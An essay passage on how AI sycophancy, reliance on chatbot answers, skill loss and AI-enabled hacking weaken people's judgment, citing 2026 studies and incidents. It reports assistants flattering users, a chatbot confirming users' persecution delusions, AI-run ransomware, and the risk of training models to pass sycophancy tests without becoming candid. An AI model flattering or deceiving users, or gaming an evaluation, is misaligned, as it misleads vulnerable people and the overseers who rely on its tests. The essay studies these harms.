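The pharmacist's judgment can also get worse when nobody is trying to harm it. An AI assistant may agree with a mistaken idea because people preferred agreeable answers during its training. The pharmacist may stop checking doses because the software is usually right, or may have no time to check them. Threat models in cybersecurity and OPSEC usually start from an adversary, so they are little help in these cases.

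### Why assistants agree with their users

Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. Much of it seems to come from a common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People pick the answer they prefer from each pair. Developers train a reward model to predict those choices, then train the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, those answers score higher.

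Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how this bias grows. In their model, training changes the probability of each possible answer according to its reward *r*:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(βr)

Here β measures how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. Suppose that when a user says something false, the assistant agrees 30 per cent of the time before this training, and that human raters prefer agreement to correction in 60 per cent of comparisons. Under the standard formula for learning rewards from comparisons, the reward for agreement is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher than the reward for correction, so each unit of β multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5.

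| Training pressure (β) | Answers that agree with the false statement |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 1 | 39% |
| 3 | 59% |
| 5 | 76% |

A mild preference among the raters can therefore produce an assistant that usually endorses the false statement. The pressure amplifies a bias in the ratings but doesn't create one, and it has nothing to amplify if the assistant never agreed with the statement in the first place. Shapira and colleagues found in experiments that rewards often favoured agreement.

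In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used in training, which probably weakened another signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off. But the company had no test for sycophancy, and the users who tried the update liked it, so it went ahead with the launch. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

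### What agreement does to judgment

An agreeable assistant can mislead even someone who reasons well. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, showed this with a classic puzzle in which people try to discover a hidden rule about sets of three numbers. The first example is 2-4-6, and the rule is that all three numbers are even. Many people guess that the numbers must go up by two. If the assistant then offers 8-10-12, the guess looks stronger, because three even numbers picked at random would rarely go up by two. But the assistant chose the example to fit the guess, and would have done so whichever rule was correct. The example's likelihood ratio is therefore 1, as it was for the websites that copied the first report about the blood-pressure drug.

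In the experiment, 557 people played three rounds with versions of GPT-5.1. Of those with the ordinary chatbot, 5.9 per cent found the rule, compared with 29.5 per cent of those who saw random sets of even numbers. The ordinary chatbot also raised people's confidence about as much as a deliberately sycophantic one did. But the puzzle made people depend on the chatbot for all their examples, and outside the laboratory they can usually find some elsewhere.

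Being agreed with can also affect how people treat one another. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 Americans discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Some used a sycophantic version, about as agreeable as leading commercial models, and others used a more critical one. Those with the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and half a point less willing to apologise or repair the relationship in other ways. They also trusted the chatbot more and were keener to use it again. In a related experiment with invented conflicts, sycophantic advice had much the same effect whether people thought it came from an AI or a person.

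These results compare an agreeable assistant with a critical one, so they don't show whether people would be better off with no assistant. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested this in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, such as investing money, forecasting share prices and dividing a sum with a stranger. Participants said which way they leaned, then some consulted an AI. It gave 63 per cent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together with the AI than without it. Their accuracy also improved slightly on questions with a right answer. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the results, 82 per cent had expected the AI to drive people further apart.

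A more sycophantic version brought people together less, but still didn't drive them further apart than having no AI. Conlon and Schwardmann think users expect some flattery and allow for it, while still learning from the facts in the answer. Choices converged less among people who used AI less often, which fits this explanation.

An agreeable assistant may therefore be worse than a candid one but still better than none, at least when it has useful facts to offer. The result for investments may not apply to a quarrel between friends, where the assistant has only one side's account and usually has few facts to add.

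Candid AI is hard to sell because users like it less. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had about 400 people use one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini to discuss policy or get comments on their emails. In a separate test, where a simulated user repeatedly challenged the model, the version told to put accuracy first was right 82 per cent of the time and the ordinary version 60 per cent. But the human participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying. They rated the two flattering versions no higher than the ordinary one. Similarly, participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment found the extra-sycophantic AI less useful and less enjoyable, and a check of 102 other models showed no trend towards more sycophancy. Companies seem to have a commercial reason to keep sycophancy at about its present level, but not to increase it.

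### Accepting wrong answers

Cognitive offloading means handing mental work to a tool, such as using a calculator for arithmetic. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for going further and adopting an AI's answer as one's own judgment with hardly any checking.

The researchers used puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, 359 people tried seven such puzzles, and two-thirds of them could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly set the chatbot to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random.

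| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

People consulted the chatbot on about half the puzzles. When it gave them a wrong answer, they followed it about 80 per cent of the time.

The same figures also show why people rely on such tools. Those with the chatbot got about 51 per cent of the puzzles right overall, slightly more than those without it, even though the chatbot was wrong half the time. If people had kept using it in the same way, it would have been worth having as long as it was right on about 36 per cent of puzzles. According to *Research finds AI users scarily willing to surrender their cognition to LLMs* (2026), Shaw and Nave accept that surrender is "not inherently irrational", since some AI systems may give better answers than their users would.

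Calibration, the match between how confident people are and how often they are right, got worse. Access to the chatbot raised average confidence by about 12 points, from 65 to 77 per cent, but accuracy by only about 5 points. Confidence did not clearly fall among people who had received more wrong answers.

An AI's answer can also stop people from admitting that they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong, and let participants decline to answer. In the first of five experiments, people declined 36 per cent of the time without the AI and 6 per cent with it. In another experiment, access to the AI cut the share of correct answers from 28 to 10 per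 cent and raised confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100.

Small payments for right answers and fines for wrong ones made people consult the AI less and improved their accuracy. But they were still far less willing to say "I don't know" than people without the AI. Showing the AI's advice automatically, as many search engines now do, had about the same effect as letting people ask for it.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation can't explain these results, because the advice was so poor. But the participants couldn't have known the advice was poor, and someone who has usually had good answers from AI models might reasonably expect another. Their mistake was to be so confident in an unchecked answer on an obscure subject.

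People can learn to distrust a bad adviser if they find out when it is wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which people discussed five science and logic questions with an AI that argued for the right answer, the wrong one or a mixture. Participants who saw the correct answer after each conversation followed a consistently right AI 67 per cent of the time and a consistently wrong one 21 per cent of the time. Without this feedback, they followed the wrong AI 48 per cent of the time and the right one 38 per cent, a gap that may be due to chance. Participants' trust tended to start high and fall only when they had evidence of errors.

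The gambler with the false odds could at least learn from the race results. Someone who asks an AI about a career or a marriage may wait years for a result and may never find out how the alternative would have turned out.

### Too little time to check

Overload weakens judgment by leaving people less time to think about each question. In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some participants 30 seconds per puzzle. Without the chatbot, the limit cut accuracy from 47 to 33 per cent. Participants who often used the chatbot scored 71 per cent under the limit when it was right and 12 per cent when it was wrong, compared with 80 and 20 per cent without a limit. The limit mainly reduced people's ability to work out an answer for themselves, which makes a reliable assistant more valuable and a faulty one more dangerous. It did not clearly make them more likely to follow wrong advice once they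 had asked for it.

A timed puzzle only roughly resembles a working day full of AI-written messages, but the volume of material that AI systems produce does make checking harder. In the 2026 debating contest, the unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. Checking them all at two minutes each would take about an hour and a quarter. An office assistant that writes long, well-meant summaries can impose the same burden, and the reader will probably check a few claims and trust the rest.

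### Delegating a skill and losing it

A pharmacist who lets software calculate doses is delegating sensibly if the software makes fewer mistakes and the pharmacist can still spot an absurd dose. The pharmacist will calculate by hand less often, but has lost the skill only if they can no longer do the calculation when the software is down. Even then, the loss matters only if somebody still needs the skill, either to do the work or to notice that the tool has failed.

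*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about navigation. Someone who uses satellite positioning and forgets how to steer by the stars has lost a skill, but not the ability to see the world accurately or act on their own values. The paper counts the loss of a skill as disempowering only if the person needs that skill to do either.

To detect a loss of skill, researchers have to take the AI tool away and test people again. Most experiments on AI advice don't do this, so they measure only reliance. Shaw and Nave cite research on endoscopy (examining the inside of the body with a camera), which reported that doctors who repeatedly deferred to AI became worse at diagnosis without it. People's unaided accuracy also fell over four weeks in a small study of fake news by Rani and colleagues, but that study had no comparison group.

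### Distorted beliefs in real conversations

Laboratory experiments can't show how often such harm happens in ordinary use. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom worked at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, looked for signs of it in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. An AI model rated each relevant conversation for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, moral judgments or actions, so nobody had to read private messages.

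| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs about reality | 0.076% |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis | about 0.3% |

About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort beliefs. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations. The risk was concentrated in personal subjects. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software.

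Claude more often distorted beliefs by agreeing than by inventing facts. In some conversations it used words such as "CONFIRMED" to endorse users' claims that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them, or that they were prophets. Most of these conversations escalated as users built on each confirmation and sought another. In other conversations, Claude wrote romantic messages that users apparently sent unchanged, and some later regretted sending them.

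The figures are rough. The rating model came within one level of human judges more than 95 per cent of the time, but the scale had only four levels. Sharma and colleagues regard their counts of actual harm as a minimum, because a single conversation seldom shows what the user did afterwards. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, the share with at least moderate potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025, for unclear reasons.

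Delusions are the most serious form of distorted belief. "AI psychosis" is an informal name for psychotic symptoms that appear or worsen in connection with chatbot use. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a vulnerable person's intensive use combines with the chatbot's sycophancy and false statements. The number puzzle suggests how this could work. The person asks about a suspicion, the chatbot confirms it, and the person mistakes that answer for fresh evidence and asks the next question with a firmer belief.

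Individual cases fit this account but can't prove it. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradicted medical advice, but drugs had set off the episode. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who had exchanged thousands of messages over three months with a chatbot whose replies suggested she had supernatural powers. She also arrived at hospital with a fever, a racing heart and a week of total insomnia, and doctors investigated physical causes. People with psychosis have also built their delusions around the technology of the day for over a century, as *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* points out.

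Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) made the best attempt so far to count cases of AI psychosis in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, by searching patient records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that cases were rare among 215,712 people who had received mental health care there. Dolan (2026) reports in *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real* that 61 per cent of cases involved patients in their first episode of psychosis. Chatbots might help to bring on the illness in such people, or people who are newly ill might be less able to recognise a delusion, or they might be younger and use chatbots more.

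The study can't be used to estimate a rate among chatbot users, because it covered patients in care, many of whom may never have used a chatbot. It would also miss anyone who never sought treatment and any patient whose doctor did not record the chatbot use.

Coincidence makes the cases harder to interpret. ChatGPT alone has about a billion weekly users. If 25 in every 100,000 people have a first psychotic episode each year, about 250,000 of those users would have one even if chatbots had no effect, and many of them would have talked to ChatGPT about their delusions. To measure the added risk from chatbots, researchers would have to compare heavy users with otherwise similar people who use them little. They would also need to know whether the heavy use began before the illness, since long nights of messaging can be an early symptom of mania.

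### Does a threat need an adversary?

Some researchers include all this in cognitive security. *CogSLLaM* (Mator, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) counts a chatbot's mistaken or misleading output as a cognitive-security risk even without an attacker. Cybersecurity offers some precedent, since it also has to deal with accidents. The pharmacist's backup, for example, protects the records from a fire as well as from a criminal.

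Commercial pressure can also resemble an adversary. A company that trains its models on users' approval may exploit a weakness that nobody at the company had in mind. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, so training on those ratings could weaken people's judgment in the way an attacker would want.

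But companies and attackers respond differently when someone finds the problem. An attacker who meets a defence looks for a way round it, whereas OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update and promised to let such behaviour block future launches. OpenAI's response was ordinary safety engineering, in which people trace a fault to its cause, correct it and add a test so that it doesn't return. Developers still need some of a security expert's suspicion, because they can train a model to pass a sycophancy test without making it more candid elsewhere.

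Public health is a better guide to delusions. Its researchers would ask who is most at risk, whether the risk rises with hours of use and how many cases would have happened anyway. Searching for a culprit would have done little to help the 13-year-old girl. Teachers can probably do more than security staff for people who lose a skill through lack of practice.

Security thinking is most useful where an attacker could exploit a weakness that arose by accident. A pharmacist who no longer checks an AI assistant's answers will also accept an answer based on a page that an attacker planted. An intruder who altered the assistant would not need to be persuasive.

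## How hacking can damage people's reasoning

An intruder can change what people believe by tampering with sources they trust. Readers may believe a lie on a hijacked news site because of the site's reputation, and a pharmacist who trusts the dose on the screen will act on one that somebody has altered. Spies and criminals did such things before AI models could hack. The models make break-ins easier, but this affects people's beliefs only if someone uses the access to mislead or frighten them, or if the fear of a break-in changes what they can read.

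### What cyber-capable models can do

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model for long programming tasks that turned out to be very good at hacking, although Anthropic had not trained it specifically for that. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) recount in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* that Anthropic reported thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and limited public access to the model. The UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos had completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which had comparable abilities, also in April.

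Anthropic's Project Glasswing uses such models to find flaws in important software so that maintainers can repair them before attackers find them. Maintainers repair the flaws more slowly than the project finds them. In November 2026, Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* described a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck. In Anthropic's public ledger, VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers.

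By mid-November, the number of software flaws recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000, more than twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit has hardly changed, at about 1.4 per cent, so the number of exploited flaws has also about doubled, to roughly 1,400 so far this year.

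Happe and colleagues reviewed the abuse reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish, and found that criminals and spies mostly used AI models to speed up what they already did, such as gathering information, debugging malicious software and writing phishing messages. They rarely used the models for new kinds of attack. But in July 2026 researchers documented JadePuffer, the first ransomware operation that an AI model carried out entirely by itself, and someone used a freely available program to hack Thailand's finance ministry autonomously.

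Hacking can affect people's beliefs by several routes, and the evidence for them varies.

| Route | Documented | Conjectural |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen private data | Leaks during elections; threats against dissidents | AI-run blackmail of very large numbers of people |
| Trusted accounts and news sites taken over | False announcements; planted articles | Takeovers of many outlets at once |
| Altered records | Deleted wiki pages; altered copies in a web archive | Unnoticed changes that mislead a whole population |
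| Weakened authentication | Weaknesses in the mathematics of some cryptography | Forged signatures on messages or media |
| Loss of reliable sources | Precautionary shutdowns in October 2026 | People turning to worse sources as a result |
| Strain on judgment | False or withdrawn claims of hacking | Lasting fatigue or distrust |

The attackers in the older cases did not have such models, and most needed only a stolen password. AI clearly mattered in the shutdowns of October 2026, because researchers had used it to find the flaws.

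### Stolen private data

The best-documented route is hack-and-leak, in which attackers steal private material and publish it, sometimes altered, to influence an audience. According to an American indictment, Russian military intelligence officers stole emails in 2016 from the Democratic Party and from John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. They got Podesta's password with a fake security warning. WikiLeaks published nearly 20,000 of the party's emails just before the convention that nominated Clinton, and the party's chair resigned. Nobody has established how many votes the leaks changed.

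The 2024 leak was much less successful. American prosecutors charged three Iranians with stealing documents from Donald Trump's campaign and offering them to journalists and to people connected with the rival campaign. Politico, the New York Times and the Washington Post received material and chose not to publish it, although an independent journalist later published one file. The theft worked in both years, and the main difference was what publishers did with the stolen material.

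Leaked emails can mislead people even when every word is genuine. Suppose one email in a thousand looks bad out of context. An honest politician with 20,000 emails will have about 20 that look bad, and the thief will publish those. Nearly every large mailbox contains some emails like these, so finding 20 is very weak evidence that this politician is worse than others, though readers who have never seen the contents of an ordinary mailbox may think it is strong.

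A leak can also make forgeries believable. In 2017 the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, showed that somebody had altered a document stolen from the journalist David Satter before publishing it. The changes made it look as though he was organising critical coverage of the Russian government, and the genuine material around them helped make them believable. A commenter on *Do not be surprised if LessWrong gets hacked*, a post on a discussion forum, writes that many of the "Epstein emails" that spread widely on social media are fake, and that people accept them only because a real leak took place.

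Hackers can also use stolen data to frighten people into silence, even when the victims know who is threatening them. In March 2026 the US Justice Department seized four web domains controlled by Iran's intelligence ministry. According to Security Management's *Cognitive Warfare Is Exploiting Polarization, Both in Nations and Companies*, the ministry had used them to publish stolen personal data, send death threats to Iranian dissidents and journalists in the United States, and look for partners to commit violence.

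Blackmail on a far larger scale is still conjecture. The LessWrong post, by one of the forum's administrators, points out that mass blackmail emails already exist but are usually bluffs. The sender claims to know that the recipient watches pornography and threatens to tell the recipient's friends and family, without knowing who they are. Real data would make the threat credible, but somebody would have to read it first. A person reading one email every ten seconds for 2,000 hours a year would need about 280 years to read 10,000 stolen mailboxes of 20,000 emails each. AI models can do this reading instead.

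The administrator, who is not a security professional, also gives reasons for doubt. Probably well under half of stolen datasets ever circulate publicly, and thieves who break into a forum are more likely to search it for passwords and cryptocurrency keys than for secrets. One commenter guessed that a flood of leaks would make people stop caring about them, and another replied that leaks would remain a useful weapon. Both could be right if the public lost interest in strangers' secrets but the victims' employers and families still cared.

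Private data could also help an impostor. The FBI's *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (October 2026), a joint warning with agencies from several other countries, described hackers who had been stealing emails and passwords from organisations around the world. Using the stolen data for tailored deception would be a further step beyond the documented theft.

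Personal information adds little to political persuasion, but it may matter more in fraud, where the impostor has to pass as a specific person or company. An impostor posing as a pharmacist's supplier is more convincing if they can quote last Tuesday's order number and the supplier's apology for the delay than if they only know the pharmacist's age and politics.

### Trusted accounts and news sites

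Account hijackings are also well documented. The false White House message of 2013 came from the Associated Press's real account. In January 2024, hijackers used the US Securities and Exchange Commission's X account to announce falsely that the agency had approved the first funds to hold bitcoin directly. Bitcoin's price rose by more than $1,000, then fell by more than $2,000 after the agency denied the news. The lie was believable because investors expected the approval, which came a day later. The hijackers did not need a software flaw because they had used a false identity card at a phone shop to take over the number linked to the account.

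In 2020 the security firm FireEye described a campaign, which it named Ghostwriter, in which attackers had broken into news sites in eastern Europe and published false articles hostile to NATO. Checking the web address would not have exposed these articles, because they were on the real sites.

Cyber-capable models could make such takeovers more common, since many publishers run the same software. For example, sites built with WordPress and Drupal use PHP, a programming language that runs on web servers. The US National Security Agency warned that the two flaws that caused the PHP emergency of October 2026 often gave "a direct path to the server's file system or database", according to Geo News' *Websites go dark worldwide as AI exposes critical security flaws* (2026). A newspaper's articles are typically stored in that database.

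If attackers used a flaw like this on several news sites at once, readers could no longer check a story by looking for it elsewhere, as they could with the White House message. AI assistants that search the web would have the same problem, and the attackers would not need to build a convincing fake site for them to find. This is conjecture, because the public reports on the PHP flaws describe attempts to control servers, not false news stories.

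### Altered records

People notice false headlines and missing pages. On 5 March 2026, staff at the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, accidentally activated dormant malicious code during a security review. According to VPNCentral's *Wikipedia briefly locked editing after malicious JavaScript worm vandalized Meta-Wiki*, the code ran for 23 minutes and deleted pages on Meta-Wiki, a site where volunteers coordinate their work. The foundation stopped all editing for about two hours while engineers cleaned up. The damage was obvious and probably misled very few people.

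Altered text is harder to notice. The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's internal newspaper, reported in the same month that the English edition had turned against archive.today, partly because of altered content. The site stores copies of web pages, which editors use to prove what a page once said. The archive's owner, not an intruder, seems to have been responsible, but an altered copy would mislead a reader who relied on it either way.

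Ordinary checks can miss small changes. Suppose an intruder alters 10 of the pharmacy's 10,000 prescription records. If the pharmacist compares 100 randomly chosen records with the paper originals, the chance of finding any of the changes is about 10 per cent. A computer that compares the whole file with a backup made before the intrusion will find all ten.

If the pharmacist learns that somebody has changed ten records but not which ones, any given record is still 99.9 per cent likely to be right, but the pharmacist can't safely dispense from any of them without checking. An attacker could therefore damage trust in a large database by changing a tiny part of it, or just by claiming to have done so.

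This sort of harm is plausible for hospitals, land registries and electoral rolls, but no case described here shows an intruder quietly altering public records and changing what a population believed. It may not have happened, or the successful cases may still be undiscovered. The lack of examples is therefore weaker evidence than it would be for hijacked accounts, which people notice quickly.

### Cryptography and signed messages

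A digital signature is a code that the sender computes from a message and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can use the signature to confirm that the holder of the secret key signed the message and that nobody has changed it since. Some cameras and editing programs sign pictures this way.

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had discovered mathematical flaws in some of the cryptographic methods on which internet security depends. These flaws do not affect the new American "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics and are designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies did not name any algorithm and withheld their methods. They said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public, but they moved up the switch to the new standards in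 their own systems to the first half of 2027.

The statement does not mention signatures or signed media, so it is no reason to reject a signed message today. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, took it as a strong sign that cryptography is not about to collapse.

The possible effects on belief depend on whether the weakness is in encryption or signatures. An attacker who exploited a weakness in encryption, which keeps messages secret, could read private messages but not forge them. Someone who had recorded encrypted traffic years ago might be able to read it, which would supply material for leaks. If the weakness is in signatures, an attacker could send a message that seemed to come from a bank, a ministry or a camera, and it would pass the usual check. Many older systems use the same mathematics for both encryption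 and signatures.

Moving to new cryptographic standards protects new messages but doesn't restore confidence in old signatures. Once anyone can forge an old type of signature, a ten-year-old signed photograph is good evidence only if someone trustworthy recorded its existence before forgery became possible. The liar's dividend would also grow, since people who had heard that AI broke cryptography would more readily believe a guilty official who called a real photograph a forgery. An official could make that claim now, before any such forgery is possible.

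Even an unbreakable signature shows only where a message came from. The holder of the key can lie, and someone else can steal the key or the account. The video of the killing that was used in Muzaffarnagar would have been just as misleading with its false caption if it had been correctly signed.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes how researchers used Mythos Preview, an AI model, to find a better attack on HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. No system in everyday use depended on HAWK. The researchers also improved an attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type.

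Outsiders could check the attack on HAWK more easily than the AES result. According to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, the HAWK attack ran in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone could run the code and see whether it recovered keys and signed messages of their choice. The AES result was a subtler gain in speed. A computer can check the proof of such a result, but human experts still have to judge whether the theorem as written means what people think it means.

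By contrast, the public cannot test the findings announced in December. There are good reasons to keep the methods secret, since publishing them would help attackers. But the secrecy means nearly everyone must rely on the word of two companies and the governments they have briefed.

### When reliable sources go offline

In the PHP emergency, people lost access to trustworthy websites mainly because the owners were being careful. The security company Calif and OpenAI had each used AI to find the flaws in PHP and reported them in August 2026. PHP's developers kept the flaws secret while they prepared a fix, but details leaked on 20 October, a day before the planned release. Security agencies told site owners to install the fix at once or take their sites offline.

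Many owners took their sites down. Geo News lists the Paris police, Belgium's foreign ministry and DigiD, the service Dutch people use to prove their identity to the government online. *UK orders dozens of official websites offline after flaw warnings* (McElroy, 2026) describes the British government's response. The Dutch national cybersecurity centre took down its own website, where people might have looked for advice about the flaws.

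The BBC and Wikimedia also limited access, but neither went completely offline. Graphic Online's *Websites taken down worldwide as critical cyber-security update issued* (2026) reports that the missing BBC pages included sites for programmes such as Doctor Who, and that the BBC had not confirmed a link to PHP. Wikimedia took some systems down as a precaution, and some people could not reach parts of Wikipedia. It finished its emergency maintenance at 00:30 GMT on 22 October, according to EconoTimes' *Wikipedia Outage Reports Top 3,000 During Wikimedia Security Work* (2026). The headline of TechRadar's *PHP security crisis* also names the Internet Archive among the affected sites.

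In computer security terms, this was a loss of availability without a breach, because the people who withheld the information had the right to do so. The effect is the same for a reader who wants to check a rumour. Shared software also makes sources more likely to go offline together. If the pharmacist uses four independent sources about drugs and each is offline one day in a hundred, all four will be offline together on only one day in a hundred million. But if all four run on PHP, one flaw can take them offline on the same afternoon. The security company Wiz estimated that the flaws affected about 70 per cent of the internet, but the BBC could not verify this figure.

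Attackers might exploit such a shutdown, since a false report spreads more easily when the people who could contradict it are unreachable. An AI assistant might also rely on less reliable pages if it could not open the good ones, as chatbots do when reliable sources have published little on a subject. Both effects are conjectural. The shutdowns are well documented, but the reports do not measure what people read instead or whether they believed anything false as a result. Most of the disruption they describe was partial or brief, and radio, television and many news sites kept working.

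### Alarms that the public cannot check

During the emergency, people also had to decide how worried to be. On 22 October, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts to use the flaws, and that German, Dutch and Japanese officials said none had worked. (PHP2Shell is the flaws' nickname, and the BSI is Germany's cybersecurity agency.) The reports changed several times over the following week, according to *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (SC Media UK) and *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026).

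| October 2026 | What the security companies reported |
|---|---|
| 23 | Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, connects an attack on a European government agency with the flaws |
| 25 | Unit 42 withdraws the claim, because it cannot confirm how the attackers got in |
| 26 | A researcher has recorded 35 successful attacks on decoy servers that he set up to be easy targets |
| 29 | GreyNoise has seen at least six successful attacks; another firm, Dream, alleges that Chinese hackers breached servers affiliated with the US government |

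A careful reader could have reached a different conclusion every few days. Denis Calderone, of the security firm Suzu Labs, told SC Media UK that many attempts are different from a working attack on one particular server, and that both are different from mass attacks that succeed almost everywhere. News of the millions of attempts made it easy to confuse the three.

Claims can also keep circulating after they are withdrawn. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (The Hacker News, 2026) referred only to attempts in its headline, but the attached summary still described a successful attack on a European government body, apparently the one Unit 42 had mentioned.

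Specialists had difficulty too. In *Observations from Running stealmybitcoin.com*, Pavur (2026) describes chats among his colleagues that were full of rumours that hackers were already breaking into websites and that every hour was critical. Slashdot's *Zoe Kleinman* (2026) quotes the BBC's technology editor, who compared the affair to an unexploded bomb and had never seen such a dramatic public response to "a cyber event that hasn't happened".

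In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) asked in December whether PHP2Shell had been a real emergency or mass hysteria. The small number of known break-ins doesn't settle this. Attackers may have failed because so many owners installed the fix or went offline, in which case the alarm was useful, or because the flaws were harder to exploit than people feared. Either way, the public would experience much the same thing, an alarming warning followed by an ordinary week.

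Such warnings have become frequent. In August 2026, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). At the 2026 rate, more than 300 new software flaws are recorded each day. Spending five minutes on each would take about 26 hours a day, and attackers would exploit only four or five of each day's flaws. An administrator who ignored every notice would be right about 98.6 per cent of them, but could still lose the company's records through one of the rest.

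Administrators sort the notices and look only at those for software they use, but ordinary people have no such list to work from. They may ignore warnings and miss the one that matters, or take every warning seriously and come to believe that nothing online is safe to trust. Either way, they would become worse at judging what to trust. Nobody in these sources has measured whether the events of 2026 had this effect, so lasting fatigue remains conjecture.

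Attackers can also lie about what they have hacked. American prosecutors alleged that, before the 2020 presidential election, two Iranians obtained data on more than 100,000 voters from a state website, sent threatening emails in the name of the far-right Proud Boys, and circulated a video that appeared to show someone hacking voter systems to create fraudulent ballots. The real data theft made the false video more convincing. Voters couldn't inspect the systems themselves, so they had to decide whether to believe the officials who said the video was false.

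Cyber-capable models make false claims of hacking more plausible, because many people have heard that AI can break into almost anything. A group could claim to have altered an electoral roll and offer a few genuine stolen records as proof. Officials would then have to show that the other records were correct, which takes much longer than making the claim.

### Will attackers turn towards people or away from them?

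Cheap AI hacking could lead attackers to deceive people more often or less often. If developers use AI to find and fix flaws in their software, attackers may find it too hard to break and concentrate on its users instead. But if attackers can buy or generate exploits cheaply, they may have less need to trick anyone.

Both predictions assume that attackers compare routes by the cost of a successful break-in, which is the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success. To see how the balance can change, suppose that tricking an employee costs £50 per attempt and works one time in twenty.

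| Route into a company's mailbox | Cost per attempt | Chance of success | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking an employee | £50 | 1 in 20 | £1,000 |
| Software flaw, before AI | £2,000 | 1 in 10 | £20,000 |
| Software flaw, with AI, company slow to patch | £50 | 1 in 10 | £500 |
| Software flaw, with AI, company quick to patch | £50 | 1 in 200 | £10,000 |

In this example, AI makes attackers switch to attacking software at the slow company, but they still trick people at the quick one. Both predictions can therefore be right for different victims. AI also makes deception cheaper. If it cut the cost of a tailored message to £5, tricking an employee would cost £100 per success and would be the better choice in every case.

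The difficult period for slow companies could last some time. Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan argue, in a summary by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, that some technologies will get repairs much later than others, so the world may see "a few years of constant hacks". Happe and colleagues also expect the technology to favour attackers in the short term, though it may help defenders later.

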